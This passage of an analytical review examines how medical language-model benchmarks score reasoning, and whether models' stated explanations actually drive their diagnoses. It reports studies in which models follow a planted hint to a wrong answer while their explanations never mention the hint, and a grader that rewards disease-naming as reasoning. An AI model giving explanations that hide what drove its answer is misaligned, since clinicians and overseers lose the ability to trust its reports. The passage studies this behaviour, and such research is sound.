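Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between reasoning recall and diagnostic accuracy in MedCaseReasoning. They take this as a sign that reasoning steps are a useful proxy for performance. Like their correlation between length and recall, the figure appears to rest on only eight models, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.94. Their results table gives recall scores for nine models, three of them fine-tuned versions of others. Across all nine, the correlation between recall and accuracy over ten attempts is 0.61.

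The researchers' choice of which reasoning to score also links recall to accuracy. Each model attempted each case ten times, and if any attempt was correct, the scored reasoning came from a correct one. Reasoning that ends in the right diagnosis probably contains more of the reasons for it. If every model's reasoning contained 60% of the reference steps when its diagnosis was right and 35% when it was wrong, a model that found the diagnosis at least once in 29% of cases would have a recall of 42%, and one that found it in 48% of cases would have a recall of 47%. Recall would then correlate perfectly with accuracy but add nothing to what accuracy already measures.

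This selection also means that recall is measured on a better-than-typical sample of a model's attempts. DeepSeek-R1 was right in 32% of single attempts, but about 48% of its scored reasoning came from correct attempts.

In MedThink-Bench, accuracy and expert reasoning scores rank some models very differently. Zhou and colleagues report that o3 had the highest accuracy, at 69.2%. MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score from the experts (0.759) but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly.

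Even if MedGemma's explanations were perfect whenever its answer was right, the explanations for its wrong answers must have contained 61% of the expert steps on average, since (0.759 − 0.384) / 0.616 ≈ 0.61. A model can earn most of the points with background knowledge and still miss the one fine distinction that decides the answer. In the earlier pneumonia question, Llama 3.3 70B got credit for two of the three steps but named the wrong bacterium.

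The reasoning score is somewhat more informative within a single model. The correlation between accuracy and the experts' reasoning scores, apparently calculated question by question for each model, averaged 0.436, so a good explanation is a moderate sign that the answer is correct. Reasoning scores are a poor basis for ranking models, and the ranking can also change with the type of case, as it did in Med Evidence Bench.

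### Training models on the reference reasoning

If recall measured a skill, teaching models the reference reasoning might also improve their diagnoses. Wu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three small models on MedCaseReasoning's 13,092 training cases. They first had each model rewrite the numbered reference lists as continuous text, without adding information. Each model rewrote its own training examples so that they wouldn't contain a stronger model's medical knowledge.

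| Model | Reasoning recall | Right diagnosis within ten attempts, MedCaseReasoning | Right diagnosis within ten attempts, hospital conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 40.7% → 52.2% | 38.2% → 50.1% | 29.5% → 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% → 48.5% | 33.2% → 47.9% | 21.2% → 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% → 48.6% | 28.7% → 42.5% | 12.3% → 25.2% |

The average relative gains were 29% in recall and 41% in accuracy. None of the conference cases were in the training data, so the last column is the most persuasive evidence that the models had learned something that carried over to cases from another source.

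It is harder to say what the models learned. They may have become better at weighing one disease against another, but they may also have learned that the answer to a published case is usually something rare and specific, which would help with the conferences too. Comparing them with a model trained on the same cases and diagnoses, but without the reasons, would show how much the reasons contributed.

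Some of the gain in recall may come from imitation. In the Wilson disease case, the fine-tuned Llama model copied the references' pattern of ruling out one diagnosis after another, but its argument against organ rejection was backwards.

Llama's rise in accuracy may be enough to explain its small gain in recall. In the invented example above, recall was 25 points higher for correct attempts than for wrong ones. If the same difference held for Llama, its 14.7-point rise in accuracy would by itself raise recall by 3.7 points, slightly more than the actual gain of 3.4 points. Qwen's 16.2-point gain in recall is much too large to explain this way.

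A lenient grader can also reward text that only looks like reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026), additional training raised reasoning recall in eight of nine groups of radiology reports. One of the two automated graders, Gemini, gave consistently higher scores than the other because it sometimes counted a disease as covered when the model had only mentioned it. A model could raise its recall with such a grader by naming more diseases.

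Better evidence comes from training that does not use the benchmark's references. Shen and colleagues turned guideline recommendations into small programs, used the programs to generate practice questions, and trained Qwen3.5-9B on those questions. The model's accuracy on MedCaseReasoning rose from 32.7% to 41.4%, and in a physician evaluation it recovered more of the steps that clinicians had written. It could not have learned the style of the case reports from this training.

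They also used pairs of cases that differ in one detail, which is a good way to separate reasoning from learned phrasing. In the embolism example, the second case would have a chest X-ray that shows a dense patch in the lung instead of a clear one. A model that had learned only to write "the X-ray makes pneumonia unlikely" might write it for both cases. On 100 pairs where the change should alter the decision, all from guidelines the models had not trained on, the original Qwen model got both decisions right in 35. A version trained on more direct questions about guidelines got 41, and the one trained with the programs got 51. That is a clear improvement, but the best model still failed on about half of the pairs.

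### Had the models seen the questions before?

A model can also score well because it remembers the material. The memorisation test for MedThink-Bench flagged a quarter of the questions for MedGemma-27B and 11.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both models' accuracy fell notably on the unflagged questions, but their reasoning scores did not. Zhou and colleagues conclude that leakage had little influence on the reasoning scores.

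That is reasonable for the experts' exact wording, which was new. However, they did not test whether the models had seen similar reasoning, and some of the source datasets, including MedMCQA and MedExQA, come with their own explanations. A model that had memorised the general argument could restate it without remembering the question word for word. They also could not test o3, because the method requires control over the randomness of a model's answers, which o3 does not allow.

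Memorisation does not explain MedGemma's side of the contrast with o3. If MedGemma had memorised some of the answers, its accuracy without memorisation would be below 38.4%, and the gap between its explanations and its answers would be even wider. Models may also have memorised case reports in MedCaseReasoning, since some have been public for twenty years.

### What happens when a step disappears?

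None of these results shows that the stated reasoning produced the answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), an explanation is faithful only if its steps are causally relevant and the conclusion depends on them. A grader cannot check this by reading the finished text. Checking it requires changing something, such as a reasoning step, and seeing whether the answer changes.

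*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 questions from MedQA. The models answered each question in at most five steps, and each step had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again.

| Model | Correct at first | Removals that changed the answer | Removals that spoiled a right answer | Removals that corrected a wrong answer |
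|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 11% | 9% | 22% |

Only about one removal in ten changed the answer. Removing steps lowered overall accuracy for all three models, to 90%, 78% and 84%. Afolabi and colleagues say that it improved predictions more often than it harmed them, but they compare percentages of different totals. For ChatGPT-5, removals corrected 31% of the wrong answers and made 5% of the right answers wrong. Because the model started with 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, that comes to about 2.5 answers corrected and 4.6 made wrong.

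The main finding is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers blanked out a phrase in the question, but the same information sometimes remained elsewhere in it. For example, after they blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections" in a question about a baby, the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections.

A good diagnosis often survives the loss of one finding. If someone deleted the swollen calf from the embolism case, a competent doctor would still diagnose an embolism from the CT scan, even though the calf may have played a part in the original diagnosis. Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse, because an answer can stay the same if the other four options are even less likely. No doctors took the test, so it is unclear whether 10% is low for a sound reasoner.

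In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with six models and 150 questions. The answer changed for 23.3% of the clinical concepts that the models cited. The rate was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). The researchers attribute this difference to shortcuts that the models justify afterwards. Redundancy would produce the same pattern, since easy questions tend to contain several clues to the right answer.

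Random variation would have the same effect. When the same models answered unchanged questions ten times, about 12% of answers differed from the model's most common answer to that question. If the removal test used the same settings, random variation could account for around half of the 23.3%. It would also affect difficult questions most, because models are less consistent on them.

### Editing the reasoning and planting hints

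Changing the model's written reasoning is a more direct test. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, shortened it, deleted steps, replaced key words or changed the order, then let the model continue to an answer. For 11 of 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points on average. The models still had the question, so they could have worked out the answer again, but in that case their answers did not depend on the reasoning that a doctor would have read.

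They also edited the questions. In one about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Most of the models in this audit are small or fairly old, and newer ones may make this mistake less often.

Results from stronger models vary widely. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence of reasoning at a time. On MedQA, this changed the answer less than 2% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 24% for o4-mini and 48% for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode. So a finding about one model's explanations may not hold for another's.

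Even if removing a single step rarely changes a model's answers, the reasoning as a whole may still be useful. Writing out steps raised GPT-OSS 120B's MedQA accuracy by 76 points, but removing any single step changed only about 1% of its answers. The steps seem to have helped as a group, though no single step was usually necessary.

The clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations comes from planted hints. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell to between 13% and 26%. The researchers ran an automated search of the explanations for these answers and found that ChatGPT-5 and Gemini never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. The explanations usually gave medical reasons instead. Redundancy can't explain this result, because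 the hint changed most of the answers.

An explicit hint is an artificial test, since models learn to follow what users tell them. In a hospital, though, a referral letter might give a similar hint, such as "probable pneumonia", and the model might agree with it but cite only the cough and the fever as evidence.

Researchers still lack a good way to validate these tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that validation relies on expert labels or on tasks built to reveal the true intermediate steps, and the results may not carry over to other tasks. Jiang and colleagues recommend studying faithfulness in separate experiments, because a response can be complete and correct even if its stated reasoning did not cause the answer.

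### Reasoning that developers do not release

The correlation of 0.71 leaves out o3, the most accurate model in Wu and colleagues' comparison, because its full reasoning is private and can't be scored. Researchers can ask such a model to write down its thinking, but Wu and colleagues point out that this text is not the full reasoning behind the diagnosis.

Zhou and colleagues scored the explanation that o3 gave with its answer. This is fair from the point of view of a reader, who sees nothing else, but it may compare one model's summary with another's full reasoning. That mismatch might partly explain why o3 had the best accuracy but not the best reasoning score. If o3 rejected four options in its hidden reasoning and then explained only the fifth, it would lose credit for work it had done.

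Access to a model's full reasoning would allow a fairer comparison of recall, but it would not show whether that reasoning is faithful. Xu and colleagues tested a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is entirely visible. Its accuracy was 60% whether they left the reasoning intact or altered it.

### Can an explanation be useful if it did not cause the answer?

A doctor who has to accept or reject a diagnosis may not care how the model arrived at it. Sim and Chen (2025) argue in *Critique of impure reason* that a model's stated reasons let clinicians work out why its suggestion differs from their own. In the embolism example, the model claimed that a normal temperature rules out pneumonia. A doctor can see that this is false and reconsider pneumonia, whether or not the claim influenced the model's answer.

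Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" when it does not drive the answer, but say it may still help a reader check the answer. ER-Reason's experiment with physicians' rationales also suggests that written reasoning can improve a model's diagnosis when someone else wrote it.

Recall and factuality are useful for checking a single answer even if the explanation is unfaithful, because an explanation that contains the right findings gives the doctor more to verify. But the doctor can check only the stated reasons. If the referral letter actually led the model to its diagnosis and the explanation omits this, every stated reason could be true and the diagnosis still wrong.

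Faithfulness matters more when someone wants to predict what the model will do next. Hospital staff who read 50 good explanations may expect equally careful reasoning about the next patient, but they are justified only if the reasoning in those explanations influenced the model's answers.

The value of an explanation also depends on who reads it. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate three models' answers to 30 patients' questions. The physicians rated ChatGPT-5 highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. The lay people, who rated how clear, practical and trustworthy the answers seemed, scored all three models about equally.
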